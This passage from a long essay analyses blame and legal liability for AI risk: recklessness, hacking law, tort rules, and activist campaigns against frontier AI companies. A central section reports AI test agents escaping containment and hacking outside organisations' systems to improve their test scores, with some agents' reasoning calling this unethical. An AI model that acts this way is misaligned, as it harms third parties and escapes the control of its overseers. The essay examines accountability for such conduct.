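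The defence of necessity applies when someone breaks the law to prevent a greater evil. In the best-known English case, from 1884, two shipwrecked sailors, Dudley and Stephens, killed a dying cabin boy and ate him to stay alive. The court convicted them of murder, though the Crown reduced their death sentences to six months in prison. If the sailors could not justify killing one person to save their own lives, a developer can hardly justify endangering millions to save its company. It would do better to argue that it is protecting everyone else from a more reckless rival.

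### "A safer company must be at the front"

The argument that a more dangerous developer would replace a company that stopped is particularly associated with Anthropic. It is a justification rather than an excuse. If it is true, the company has done nothing wrong by continuing, because the risk it takes is smaller than the one it prevents. Whether the risk is in fact smaller depends heavily on how likely a replacement is and how dangerous it would be.

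A company's own belief that it is the safest is very weak evidence. Five companies could all sincerely believe this about themselves, and at least four of them would be wrong. More convincing evidence would include:

- findings by independent evaluators, with full access, that the company's models and precautions really are safer than those of its likely replacement
- cases where its position at the front led competitors to adopt a costly precaution or a government to pass a stricter rule
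- signs that its own releases have not made competitors hurry
- conditions, published in advance, under which it will stop, and a record of keeping to them when that was expensive
- a good reason to think it could not achieve the same by studying other companies' models or by staying a little behind the front

Nobody can observe what would have happened without the company, so this evidence will never be complete. That is unfortunate for a company that really is making the world safer, but it seems fair to put the burden of proof on those who create the risk. The people whose lives are at stake did not agree to the risk and cannot see the company's internal tests.

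### People who do harm without ill will

*Enemies vs Malefactors* (Soares, 2023) argues that critics don't have to prove bad intent before they object. Critics of frontier companies sometimes feel that they do, and many people at those companies seem to mean well. Soares, an AI safety researcher, was writing about bad behaviour within communities, particularly that of Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. People were arguing over whether he had cynically exploited the effective altruism movement or had sincerely but foolishly tried to do good.

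Soares doubts that there is usually a clear line between the two. People who exploit a community often tell themselves stories that justify everything they do, and they may sincerely try to live by the community's values. He suggests using the old word "malefactor" for anyone who repeatedly causes harm, whatever they intended, and defending the community against them. He admits he does not know how to do this without also hurting innocent people.

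Some readers thought he had dismissed motives too quickly. One described a racing cyclist who accepted a drink from a rider on another team, then threw the half-full water bottle into a ditch. The cyclist nearly lost his place on his team, but he hadn't understood how badly he was breaking the sport's norms, and he behaved much better once he did. Another reader suggested watching whether a mistake stops after someone corrects it, as honest mistakes tend to. If it keeps recurring and benefiting the same person, it works much like an intention.

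That test works fairly well for companies, because outsiders can see how a company responds to criticism even if they can't tell what its chief executive intends. If a company shortens its safety testing once and then restores it, it may have made an honest mistake. If it finds a new reason to shorten the testing before every major release, its good intentions do little to excuse it. A regulator could restrict such a company without deciding whether its executives are bad people. Because well-meaning people can still be reckless, campaigners can blame the executives without proving malice.

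### Reckless before anything has happened

A drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone has still done something wrong. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks say this is because the driver exposed other people to an unacceptable risk. A careful driver doesn't do that, even if they have a tragic accident. If Veluwenkamp and Hindriks are right, campaigners can blame someone before a catastrophe happens.

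A person can arguably wrong someone without hurting them. Suppose a man puts one bullet in a revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty, and the stranger never finds out. Most people would say the man still wronged the stranger by gambling with the stranger's life.

Condemning every risk would be absurd, because then nobody could drive to work. Driving is acceptable because the risk is small, nearly everyone benefits from allowing it, and drivers must follow rules that limit the danger. AI could also bring enormous benefits, including new medicines, so the existence of some risk is not enough to condemn it. But most of the people at risk have had no say, and even a small chance of extinction is a lot to impose on them.

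Treating the gamble itself as the wrong also explains how the losers of an AI race can be just as reckless as the winner. They do not cause the winner's disaster, and Kiener would not ask them to answer for it. But if they cut the same precautions for the same reasons, they took the same gamble and were only lucky that somebody else finished first.

The people who most clearly meet the conditions for recklessness today are executives and directors who can stop a release, believe it carries a serious risk of catastrophe, and go ahead without good evidence that doing so makes the world safer. Their knowledge and control are fairly easy to establish, so the main dispute is whether the risk is justified. The case against them is strongest if they have overruled their own testers to beat a competitor. If List and Pettit are right about group agents, the company is also reckless when these people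 act through its normal procedures.

The case against other contributors is weaker. A senior researcher who approves a release despite serious doubts may be reckless, but a junior engineer with the same doubts controls much less and is at most complicit. Investors and chip makers could attach safety conditions to their money and chips, and those who understand the danger but never try may share some of the blame. Ministers who know of the risk and have the power to limit it can be reckless if they do nothing, although they may reasonably disagree about which limits would work. A manager who buys software to process invoices faster contributes a little to the gradual loss of human influence, but usually doesn't know about the danger and could do almost nothing about it alone.

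## When an AI does harm nobody ordered: the Hugging Face intrusion and the law

In July 2026 AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a hub where developers share AI models and data. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to do it, but within three months a nonprofit had sued the company, a Senate subcommittee had held a hearing on rogue agents, and two senators had introduced a bill to make companies like OpenAI liable. People can therefore find someone to accuse even when an AI system's behaviour was unintended.

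### The intrusion

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had switched off some of their usual safeguards. It meant the agents to stay inside a closed test environment, but they got out. According to the later lawsuit, about 700 of them took part, looking for data that would help them score better on the test (Constantin, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, 2026).

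Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI identified its own models as the intruders some days later, as Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish recount in *AI Gone Rogue* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr. Anthropic then reviewed its own test records and found that its models had entered the systems of three other organisations, two of which had not noticed. By late August, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute had also disclosed serious containment failures, according to the research institute LawAI (2026).

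Some experts readily blamed people for the Hugging Face break-in, calling it "a case of human hubris, not rogue AI", because people had chosen to switch off the safeguards. In Tucker's *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026), Jack Nelson, a security chief and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, compared the situation to a tiger owner who leaves the cage unlocked, not wanting the tiger to hurt anyone but knowing that it could. That is an accusation of recklessness or negligence, but American hacking law mostly requires intent.

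### Why hacking law fits badly

The central offence in the main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, is intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information from it. Prosecutors must also be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (Sokhansanj, 2026) notes that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in, and AI agents are now testing that assumption. No person at OpenAI picked Hugging Face as a target.

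Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told senators that if you took any of the long reports on the incident and replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee", the result "would read like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt" (quoted in Johnson 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). This is good rhetoric, because people feel less outrage when an algorithm does wrong than when a person does. But the swap also changes the legal position. A company can be guilty of a crime because its employee committed one, but an AI agent cannot commit a crime, so the company cannot be guilty on that basis.

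Cohen and colleagues think prosecutors might still have a case. One provision of the Act covers someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and "recklessly causes damage". They argue that it could be reckless to disable the safeguards on a very capable model while leaving it any connection to the outside world. They also cite *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which an appeals court upheld the conviction of a man whose program had copied itself across a network and caused damage without further direction from him.

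The problem with this argument is that the provision requires intentional access, even though recklessness is enough for the damage. Morris meant his program to enter other people's computers, even if he did not mean to do so much harm, whereas OpenAI meant its agents to stay where they were. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that no court has yet decided how to measure intent when the intruder is an AI system.

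Leonard Bailey, who used to head a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, told Johnson that he would not consider charges under the Act as it stands. The legal news site Above the Law compares the test to a crash test and points out that companies routinely remove safeguards when they want to know how well a model can hack. The comparison is fair, but if a carmaker's test cars had already broken through the barrier once, we would want to know what the carmaker did about it before the next test.

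Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who specialises in AI and privacy, argues that only the first company to have such an incident could say it didn't know its agents were capable of this. That seems right as an argument that later companies would be reckless. It is less convincing as an argument that they would have knowledge in the strict sense, because a company can know that agents sometimes break out without being practically certain that they will do so this time.

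In June, President Trump signed an order telling the Attorney General to prioritize hacking cases that involve AI. *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that prosecutors had still filed no charges over the intrusion by 13 October, though California's attorney general had begun an inquiry.

### The Hawley–Murphy bill

Two senators want to change the Act. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have introduced a bill that would make the operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking, as Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*. The bill, called the AI Agent Accountability Act, has a different test for each, according to a Taiwanese news report, 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*:

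- An operator is liable if it knows that its agent will recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking.
- A developer is liable if it knew or should have known that its agent was able to hack, and it failed to take reasonable precautions against this.

OpenAI was both operator and developer in the Hugging Face case. The operator test would have made little difference, since it still depends on what somebody knew, but the developer test would have made a large one. OpenAI was measuring its agents' hacking ability, so it could hardly deny knowing that they might have some. The dispute would then have been about whether its containment was reasonable.

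This is close to a negligence standard, which criminal law uses sparingly. Murphy has suggested that executives could go to prison. The bill may never become law. Hawley's position puts him at odds with the White House and much of his own party, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). Bailey doubts that an amendment would help much, because hacking laws are supposed to work the same way whatever technology people use.

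### California's rule against blaming the AI

A civil court can order a company to pay or to change its behaviour without finding that anyone committed a crime. When someone in California sues a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly harmed them, the defendant may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". This rule, section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code, has been in force since 1 January 2026.

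California's legislators have therefore refused to let a learning machine's independence excuse its makers, which was the worry behind Matthias's responsibility gap. But they removed only that defence, so plaintiffs must still prove the rest of their case, and a defendant can still argue that it did not cause the harm, that it could not have foreseen it, or that others share the fault. Suppose a bank's AI agent empties a customer's account. A frontier company built the underlying model, a software firm adapted it, and the bank deployed it. Each of the three can still blame the other two, even though none can escape liability by arguing that the agent acted on its own.

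Many of these cases will probably depend on whether the harm was foreseeable. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American negligence law, predicts that developers will say nobody could have foreseen a harm because the exact path to it was new or obscure. It argues that courts should not excuse them on that ground.

### The lawsuit against OpenAI

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September 2026. CNBC described the suit as apparently the first public case that seeks to hold an AI developer liable for harm done by its rogue systems.

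LASST argues that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law, which applies to anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer or causes someone else's access. Because causing access is enough, LASST doesn't have to show that anyone at OpenAI did the hacking. Showing that OpenAI acted "knowingly" is harder. LASST alleges both that the agents themselves acted knowingly and that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, 2026). Wilful blindness means suspecting the truth and taking care not to confirm it.

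There is some evidence for the first claim. The research nonprofit METR investigated the incident, and LASST cites its finding that some agents' written reasoning described their conduct as "out of scope and unethical". Courts often attribute an employee's knowledge to the employer, but nobody knows whether they will do the same for software. It would be a little odd to hold that an agent cannot be blamed and then use its knowledge as grounds for blaming its owner.

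The second claim depends on what people at OpenAI knew before the break-in. LASST took most of its account from METR's report and from one by OpenAI itself, both published on 26 August. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) gives the dates in the complaint:

- By 26 May, agents had found a way out of the test environment and onto the internet.
- On 26 June, they took control of a piece of software in the environment.
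- On 5 July, OpenAI took the compromised software offline.
- On 7 July, it started the tests again.
- On 10 and 11 July, agents broke into Hugging Face.

The May and June dates show when the agents acted, which may be well before anyone noticed. The July dates are much worse for OpenAI. If it took the software offline because agents had compromised it, then it knew its containment had failed when it restarted the tests two days later. That would not prove that anyone expected an attack on Hugging Face. But it resembles the case of an executive who releases a model after testers have warned about it, and it is a far stronger charge than a complaint that AI is unpredictable. Law360 reported the accusation under the headline *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*.

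Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, has not joined the case. Tyler Whitmer, who founded LASST, attributes this to "structural reasons". Hugging Face's business depends on AI developers, so it may simply not want to sue one of the largest. Its absence makes the case harder to win. California's computer crime law lets the owner of a hacked system sue, and LASST is not the owner. LASST has therefore sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a private plaintiff seek a court order to stop an unlawful business practice but not collect damages.

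Even for that, LASST must show an injury of its own. It says its staff "diverted dozens of hours of work" to brief regulators and the public about the incident. In 2023 the California Supreme Court accepted a similar injury from a doctors' association that had spent staff time opposing an insurer's policy. OpenAI could still point out that section 1714.46 is about harm to the plaintiff, and that its agents attacked Hugging Face, not LASST.

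LASST wants the court to forbid OpenAI from knowingly accessing other people's computers without authorisation, directly or through its agents. It lists other incidents, including intrusions into Australian government websites, as evidence that the danger continues. OpenAI's spokesperson called the Hugging Face intrusion "a serious incident" and said the company had taken a series of actions in response, but called the lawsuit "completely without merit". At the beginning of October the case was only days old, and the court had not ruled on any of these arguments.

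### When any of several companies might have done it

Nobody disputes whose agents broke into Hugging Face. Suppose instead that agents from several companies were loose on the internet, some of them crippled a hospital chain, and no surviving record showed whose agents had done it. Courts have dealt with similar problems in tort law, which compensates people for wrongs done to them.

In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired in the direction of a third, and a pellet hit him in the eye. It could have come from either gun. Ordinarily the injured man would have lost, because he could not show that either hunter had probably done it. The California Supreme Court shifted the burden of proof to the hunters, making each liable for the whole injury unless he could prove that the pellet was not his.

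Under joint and several liability, each wrongdoer owes the victim the whole amount. The victim can collect all of it from whichever defendant has the money, but cannot collect more than the total. A defendant who pays can then try to recover a share from the others.

This seems fair with two hunters, but less so with two hundred drug companies. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a woman had developed a tumour because her mother took a drug called DES during pregnancy. About 200 companies had made DES, and after so many years she could not find out which had made the pills her mother took. The same court let her sue the makers of a substantial part of the supply. Each would pay in proportion to its share of the market, unless it could show that it had not made her mother's pills.

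Suppose the hospitals lost $100 million. Companies A, B, C and D all carelessly let their agents escape, and D has since gone bankrupt.

| | Market share | Most the hospitals can collect under joint and several liability | What it pays under the market-share rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | $100 million | $50 million |
| B | 30% | $100 million | $30 million |
| C | 10% | $100 million | $10 million |
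| D (bankrupt) | 10% | Nothing | Nothing |
| Total the hospitals receive | | $100 million | $90 million |

If B went bankrupt as well, the hospitals would still receive $100 million under joint and several liability, because the remaining wrongdoers must cover a bankrupt one's share. Under the market-share rule, the hospitals would receive only $60 million and bear the rest of the loss themselves. California has used a mixture since 1986, in which each defendant can owe all of a victim's financial losses but only its own share of the damages for pain and suffering.

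The market-share rule would fit AI badly. The makers of DES all used the same formula, so a company's sales were a reasonable measure of the danger it had created. AI models differ a great deal, and the rule would make a careful developer with half the market pay five times as much as a reckless one with a tenth. New York's highest court refused to apply the rule to handguns in 2001, partly because guns are not interchangeable. The *Summers* rule is more promising, as long as only a few companies could have caused the harm and all of them were careless.

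### A race has a winner

Neither rule covers the companies that lose a race to superintelligence, because both are for cases where nobody knows who caused the harm. If the winner's system causes a disaster, everyone may know whose system it was. Its rivals, however reckless, did not cause the harm, and tort law does not make people pay for harm they only risked.

The nearest thing to an exception is *Bierczynski v. Rogers* (1968), in which two drivers raced on a public road in Delaware and one of them hit another car. The court held both drivers liable, even though the second driver's car hit nothing, because the race itself was a wrong they had committed together. Frontier AI companies also push each other to go faster, but they compete lawfully and against each other, whereas the drivers were doing something illegal together. A judge who held the companies jointly liable just for competing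 would have to explain why the same rule didn't apply to two supermarkets in a price war.

A law against racing would change that. Without one, the Hugging Face case shows that campaigners can accuse someone when a single company's system does something nobody ordered, because one company built the agents, ran the test and chose the safeguards. The case is little help against competition itself, and even less against a gradual loss of human influence, which may cause no injury that anyone could sue over.

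### Damages nobody could pay

Liability is supposed to make companies careful by making them pay for the harm they cause. This stops working when the damage exceeds what the company is worth. Suppose a company worth $500 billion can take a shortcut that has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the company can't lose more than it has, so its expected loss is $5 billion. If the shortcut is worth $6 billion to the company, it profits on average by taking it. After an extinction there would be no plaintiffs or courts, so the threat of a lawsuit wouldn't deter anyone from risking one.

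The American law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a way around this in a 2024 paper, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Weil would have courts make developers pay for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe happens. When an AI system does modest harm in a way that could easily have been catastrophic, the developer would pay for the harm plus punitive damages that reflect the larger risk. If a certain kind of failure caused a thousand small incidents for every $1 trillion catastrophe, each incident would carry $1 billion in punitive damages. Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, so that somebody could pay and insurers would have a reason to check developers' precautions.

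One objection is that nobody knows the numbers, so a jury would be guessing. The extra charge would be $10 billion if there were a hundred incidents per catastrophe, but $100 million if there were ten thousand. American courts also might not allow such sums. The US Supreme Court held in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the ordinary damages, and adding $1 billion for a $10 million injury would be a hundred times. Legislators could write a clearer rule, but they would still have to choose a figure.

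I think secrecy is a bigger problem.

Anthropic found its three incidents after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look, and two of the organisations involved did not know anything had happened. If each discovery could have cost $1 billion, Anthropic would have had a strong reason not to look. Weil's proposal would therefore need a duty to report near misses, and the penalty for hiding one would have to exceed the damages for admitting it. 葉 reports that, at the Senate hearing on 30 September, Senator Ruben Gallego raised the lack of mandatory reporting for rogue models.

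The Hugging Face break-in is the sort of near miss Weil has in mind, since more capable agents that escaped in the same way might do far more damage. But punitive damages are added to ordinary damages, and the only company that could easily have claimed ordinary damages has not sued.

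## Naming frontier companies

Campaigners can accuse a company without waiting for a court, and frontier companies are the obvious ones to accuse. There are only a few of them, their chief executives are famous, and several have warned that AI might kill everyone. But they are good substitute targets only if the accusation is true, mobilises people, changes what the companies do and reduces the total risk.

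### What experts mean by "responsible"

Experts appear to hold the companies responsible. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 AI specialists in late 2025 about 24 risks, ranging from fraud to AI systems that pursue unintended goals. They used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings with reasons, read one another's reasons and can then revise their ratings. Over three rounds, the experts rated how responsible each of seven kinds of actor was for addressing each risk, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (primarily).

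Developers of general-purpose models had a median score of 4 or 5 on nearly all 24 risks. People affected by AI, such as consumers and employees, scored 2 or 3 on most of them.

Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation (whether the actor should lead efforts to address the risk), capability (whether it has the skills and resources) and causal influence (whether it causes or contributes to the harm). A high score for AI companies therefore does not necessarily mean that the experts blame them. Only causal influence concerns who brought the harm about, and it does not establish culpability, because the experts did not rate whether anyone had known about the danger or made a wrongful choice. We also cannot split a score into its parts. One expert might give a company a 4 for causing the problem, and another might give it a 4 because it employs the engineers who could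 fix it.

Governments, regulators and standards bodies also scored 4 or 5 on most risks. One expert thought they had even more responsibility than companies, because it "ultimately falls on them to protect the public". A high score therefore doesn't imply guilt, since standards bodies received high scores without having trained a model.

The survey supports a demand that companies act, but it also shows that experts worry about competition between developers, which no company creates alone. They rated the severity of this risk at 3.49 out of 5 on average, level with the two other highest-rated risks. They put the chance that competition would lead to a catastrophe within five years at 16.6% if organisations carried on as usual. A catastrophe meant anything that killed over a million people or cost over $100 billion.

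Whether a company is to blame still depends on what its people knew and chose. Recklessness is the most plausible charge, but it fits a catastrophe caused by a race or a single misaligned system much better than it fits a gradual loss of human influence.

Critics also disagree about what the companies are doing wrong. In *The Other AIs*, Houser (2026) calls superintelligent AI the ultimate "accountability sink", the writer Dan Davies's term for something that lets people pass on responsibility until it disappears. She argues that talking about what AI might decide to do draws attention away from what its makers are choosing to do now. She suspects that warnings of doom also help the companies raise money.

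In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) replies that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that independent experts are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the companies made the danger up, but it doesn't address Houser's better point that a sincere warning can still be a convenient distraction.

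Campaigners can accuse an executive of gambling with lives or of inventing the danger to sell a product, but the charges undermine each other, so they have to decide which one they believe.

### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The head of Anthropic had signed the same nonprofit's 2023 Statement on AI Risk. The new statement says Anthropic warns that AI which builds better AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". It accuses the company of using its safety branding to court investors, employees and the public, while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and lobbied for rules that suited it. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

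The statement had more than 1,000 signatures within a week, according to *AISN #86*, the Center's newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026). The signatories include three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics, the climate campaigner Bill McKibben, and Christopher Kutz, whose theory of complicity would make many of Anthropic's engineers accomplices. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, also signed the statement against Anthropic, although the agents that had broken into his company were OpenAI's.

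The statement's introduction explains why it singles out one firm. Anthropic's rivals are racing too, but Anthropic "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company". The statement therefore accuses Anthropic of hypocrisy, without implying that it is the most dangerous developer.

*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) lists the Center's charges that Anthropic pitched self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage while warning about it, in February 2026 dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and lobbied to weaken safety bills. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, does not dispute the warning, and wrote in September that AI had begun to improve itself at Anthropic and elsewhere, but he denies racing to reach self-improving AI first.

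The word "quietly" looks wrong, since even Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a critic of Anthropic, described the February change as "a strategic announcement to show that they're open for business". The exaggeration is minor, but it gives Anthropic something to correct in a document that is otherwise about honesty.

Two of the signatories, Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, are the chair and president of the Future of Life Institute, which ranked Anthropic first in its Summer 2026 AI Safety Index. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits*, the index gave Anthropic a C+ overall and OpenAI a C. This is more awkward for the signatories, but it doesn't contradict their statement, since a C+ is a poor grade and both companies got a D+ for existential safety. Still, someone who read only the statement might well decide to work for OpenAI instead of Anthropic.

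The coalition also agrees on a target but not on a norm the target should follow. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, signed alongside Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US. Neither could have signed a demand that suited the other, and the statement does not ask for a pause, a licence or any particular law. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center, presents the signatories' disagreement about "almost everything" as a sign of how serious the problem is. The range of views probably helped to collect signatures. But the land-mine campaigners all wanted armies to give up the same weapon, so they could tell a government what to do once they had embarrassed it.

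Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 and took the opposite approach. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) says his concern is "not about one particular company", because competition pushes all of them to underinvest in safety. He thinks it is partly luck that Anthropic has not had an incident as bad as the Hugging Face break-in. Blaming competition describes a race more accurately than blaming one company, but it is harder to turn into a campaign slogan.

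### What draws a crowd

Investors paid the statement little attention. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion the next day in the largest share sale in history, though the sale was not a fair test of the statement's effect because banks collect most of the orders in the weeks before. A better example of mobilisation came two months earlier.

On 9 September a researcher named Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic because he feared that AI could cause human extinction. He accused both Anthropic and OpenAI, writing that "Neither company is acting responsibly" (Fortune, 2026). His post had more than 100 million views within days. This response is consistent with Gamson's account, since Coxon had given people someone to be angry with.

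But earlier posts had named companies too. Another Fortune (2026) article compares Coxon's post with one by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024 complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Leike named his employer as clearly as Coxon did and was better known in the field, but his post got 6.1 million views, about a sixteenth as many as Coxon's. So naming a company cannot explain the difference. Coxon was writing two months after the Hugging Face break-in, when the public was more willing to believe that something had gone wrong.

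Coxon's complaint was also less about the two companies than it first appears. He told people that he did not think Anthropic was currently cutting corners on safety, but that he feared what competition might push even a careful company to do. He had given a structural problem what Keck and Sikkink call an intentional framing, and millions of people read about the race because he named two familiar companies.

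Polls suggest that the public is ready to think badly of AI companies. In a 2023 survey for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, 73% of American voters said AI companies should be liable for harm done by their technology, and 11% disagreed. In a 2025 Pew Research Center report, 59% of American adults had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly, and 62% had little or no confidence that the government would regulate it effectively.

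Neither poll included a question about who would be to blame for a catastrophe, and both predate the incidents of 2026. People can favour liability without caring enough to write to a legislator. The Pew figures also suggest that a campaigner who persuades people that the companies are reckless would still have to persuade them that a government they distrust could do better.

Accusing companies is at least more promising than accusing their customers. *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability* (Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado, 2025) criticises shaming individuals for using AI, as fans did to Taylor Swift over a music video. It argues that public debate has limited room, so stories about personal failings crowd out stories about policy. Accusations against companies could have the same effect. If people spend a month arguing about whether Amodei is a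 hypocrite, they have less time to consider a law that would apply to everyone.

### Asking employees to leave

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, accuses the leading companies as a group. In a speech to the UN Security Council in September 2026, he said they admit their products pose catastrophic risks but offer no convincing solutions, and say in their defense that they are locked in a race. Two weeks later, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), he asked their safety-minded staff to resign.

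Bengio blames executives but not employees. He says that Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis have often spoken about the risk and "have not done enough to address it". He does not judge employees who stay, because they have "real reasons" to, including access to information that outsiders lack. His request to them doesn't depend on their having done anything wrong. He also admits that for years he believed what he needed to believe so that he could go on doing work he loved.

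Bengio's appeal to employees is sensible because an AI company needs skilled people and cannot train new ones quickly. But it will mostly persuade those who care about safety, and their replacements will probably care less. If cautious researchers leave, the company may build the same models with fewer people to object.

Bengio answers that safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough, because it sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model "easier to ship". If so, a company may overrule its cautious researchers when caution matters most, and the world loses less when they leave. The size of the loss probably depends on the job. Someone who makes a chatbot behave well enough to sell helps the company compete, whereas someone who can delay a dangerous release may be very hard to replace.

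Where people go when they leave also matters. Benton moved to METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face intrusion, where he can still examine what the companies build. Bengio would like some of those who leave to join LawZero, a nonprofit he founded to develop safer AI, so he has a stake in where they go, though a fairly harmless one.

### What shaming changes

Publicity can change how companies behave. In a 2020 paper, the economist Matthew Johnson studied press releases in which the American workplace safety agency named employers that had committed serious violations. He found that after a press release, other nearby workplaces in the same industry broke fewer rules and had fewer injuries. The agency would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did.

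Those employers already had rules to follow and could see how to stay out of the news. AI companies have few rules on catastrophic risk, so an executive who reads that a rival is "reckless" may not know what to do differently.

Anti-sweatshop campaigners had some success without a clear legal standard. Ann Harrison and Jason Scorse studied Indonesian factories in the 1990s, when activists were shaming Nike, Reebok and Adidas over the wages their suppliers paid. Wages rose considerably in the targeted factories. Profits fell and some smaller plants closed, but they found no significant loss of jobs. This is encouraging, although paying workers more costs a shoe company far less than giving up the most capable models would cost an AI company.

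AI companies have also given way quickly when they had little to lose by it. In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had threatened to take back departing employees' shares unless they promised not to criticise the company. Altman said he was embarrassed, and within days OpenAI released former employees from the agreements.

Slowing down is a much bigger concession. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for a slowdown in September, the weekend after Coxon's resignation. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each frontier company with access like an employee's, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and that their governments then seek a wider agreement with authoritarian governments. He committed Anthropic to the first step immediately.

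Amodei had been moving in this direction for some time, although the timing makes it look as if Coxon had shamed him into it. He and his co-founder Jared Kaplan had already joined more than 1,000 AI workers in calling for ways to slow development, according to City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could 'kill all humans'*. akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the signatures made on 28 July, lists 533 people from Anthropic, more than from any other employer. In his essay, Amodei says he changed his mind because AI had started to improve much faster since the summer and because the Hugging Face intrusion had alarmed him, though he would be unlikely to mention embarrassment if that were also a reason. Coxon's post may have brought the essay forward by a few weeks, but there is no good evidence that it changed Amodei's position.

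*AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes an effect in the other direction. Public attention surged after Coxon's post, and chief executives' calls for a slowdown then increased it further. These executives were helping to publicise the danger that people accused them of creating.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is suspicious of a call to slow down from Anthropic, which was "currently winning that AI race" and preparing to sell shares. A leader benefits if everyone stops where they are. It also has the most to lose if it slows down alone, so much depends on whether the limits would restrict Anthropic as firmly as its rivals. Karpf also asks, more broadly, why anyone should let the industry police itself. Outside evaluators invited by a company are only a partial answer.

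By November, Anthropic had begun working with the evaluators, and Amodei was proposing a law with speed limits on self-improving AI. Outsiders can check the work with evaluators, which makes it more valuable than another speech. But Amodei still described a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", so critics who wanted Anthropic to stop had not persuaded him on their main point.

### The "race to the top"

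Amodei defends Anthropic by arguing that its example makes the whole industry safer, which he calls a "race to the top". According to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic publishes safety techniques that other companies can use. It also adopts a responsible practice, which attracts employees who care about it. Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies "become much more interested" in the practice.

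This is plausible, since companies do compete hard for researchers. But the evidence is Amodei's own impression, and a company can be interested in a precaution without giving anything up for it. He also says that Anthropic can do more to raise other companies' standards if it leads, but concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He believes the good effect is larger but measures neither, so a critic can accept his whole account of how the race works and still conclude that it has made the world more dangerous.

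In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Soares (2026) suggests a stricter way to judge the company. Soares, who signed the statement against Anthropic, is unsure whether expecting to be more careful than competitors can justify building a technology that threatens everyone. But he argues that anyone who builds it for that reason must also do everything in their power to change the circumstances that supposedly force them to. By that standard, a company would be at fault for treating the race as a fact of life, even if joining it could be forgiven.

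A campaign that accuses a company of hypocrisy also lets the company satisfy its critics by either keeping its promises or no longer making them. Suppose Anthropic removed every mention of safety from its advertising, never warned about extinction again and trained its next model exactly as planned. This would make nobody safer, but Anthropic would no longer be a hypocrite and the signatories would have lost their reason for singling it out.

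Activists have some reason to prefer targets with good reputations, because companies with a reputation to protect are more likely to give in. But in AI, such a company may also be more careful than the competitors that would take its customers. Targeting it would also teach companies that never promised much that they were right not to.

### When someone else takes the work

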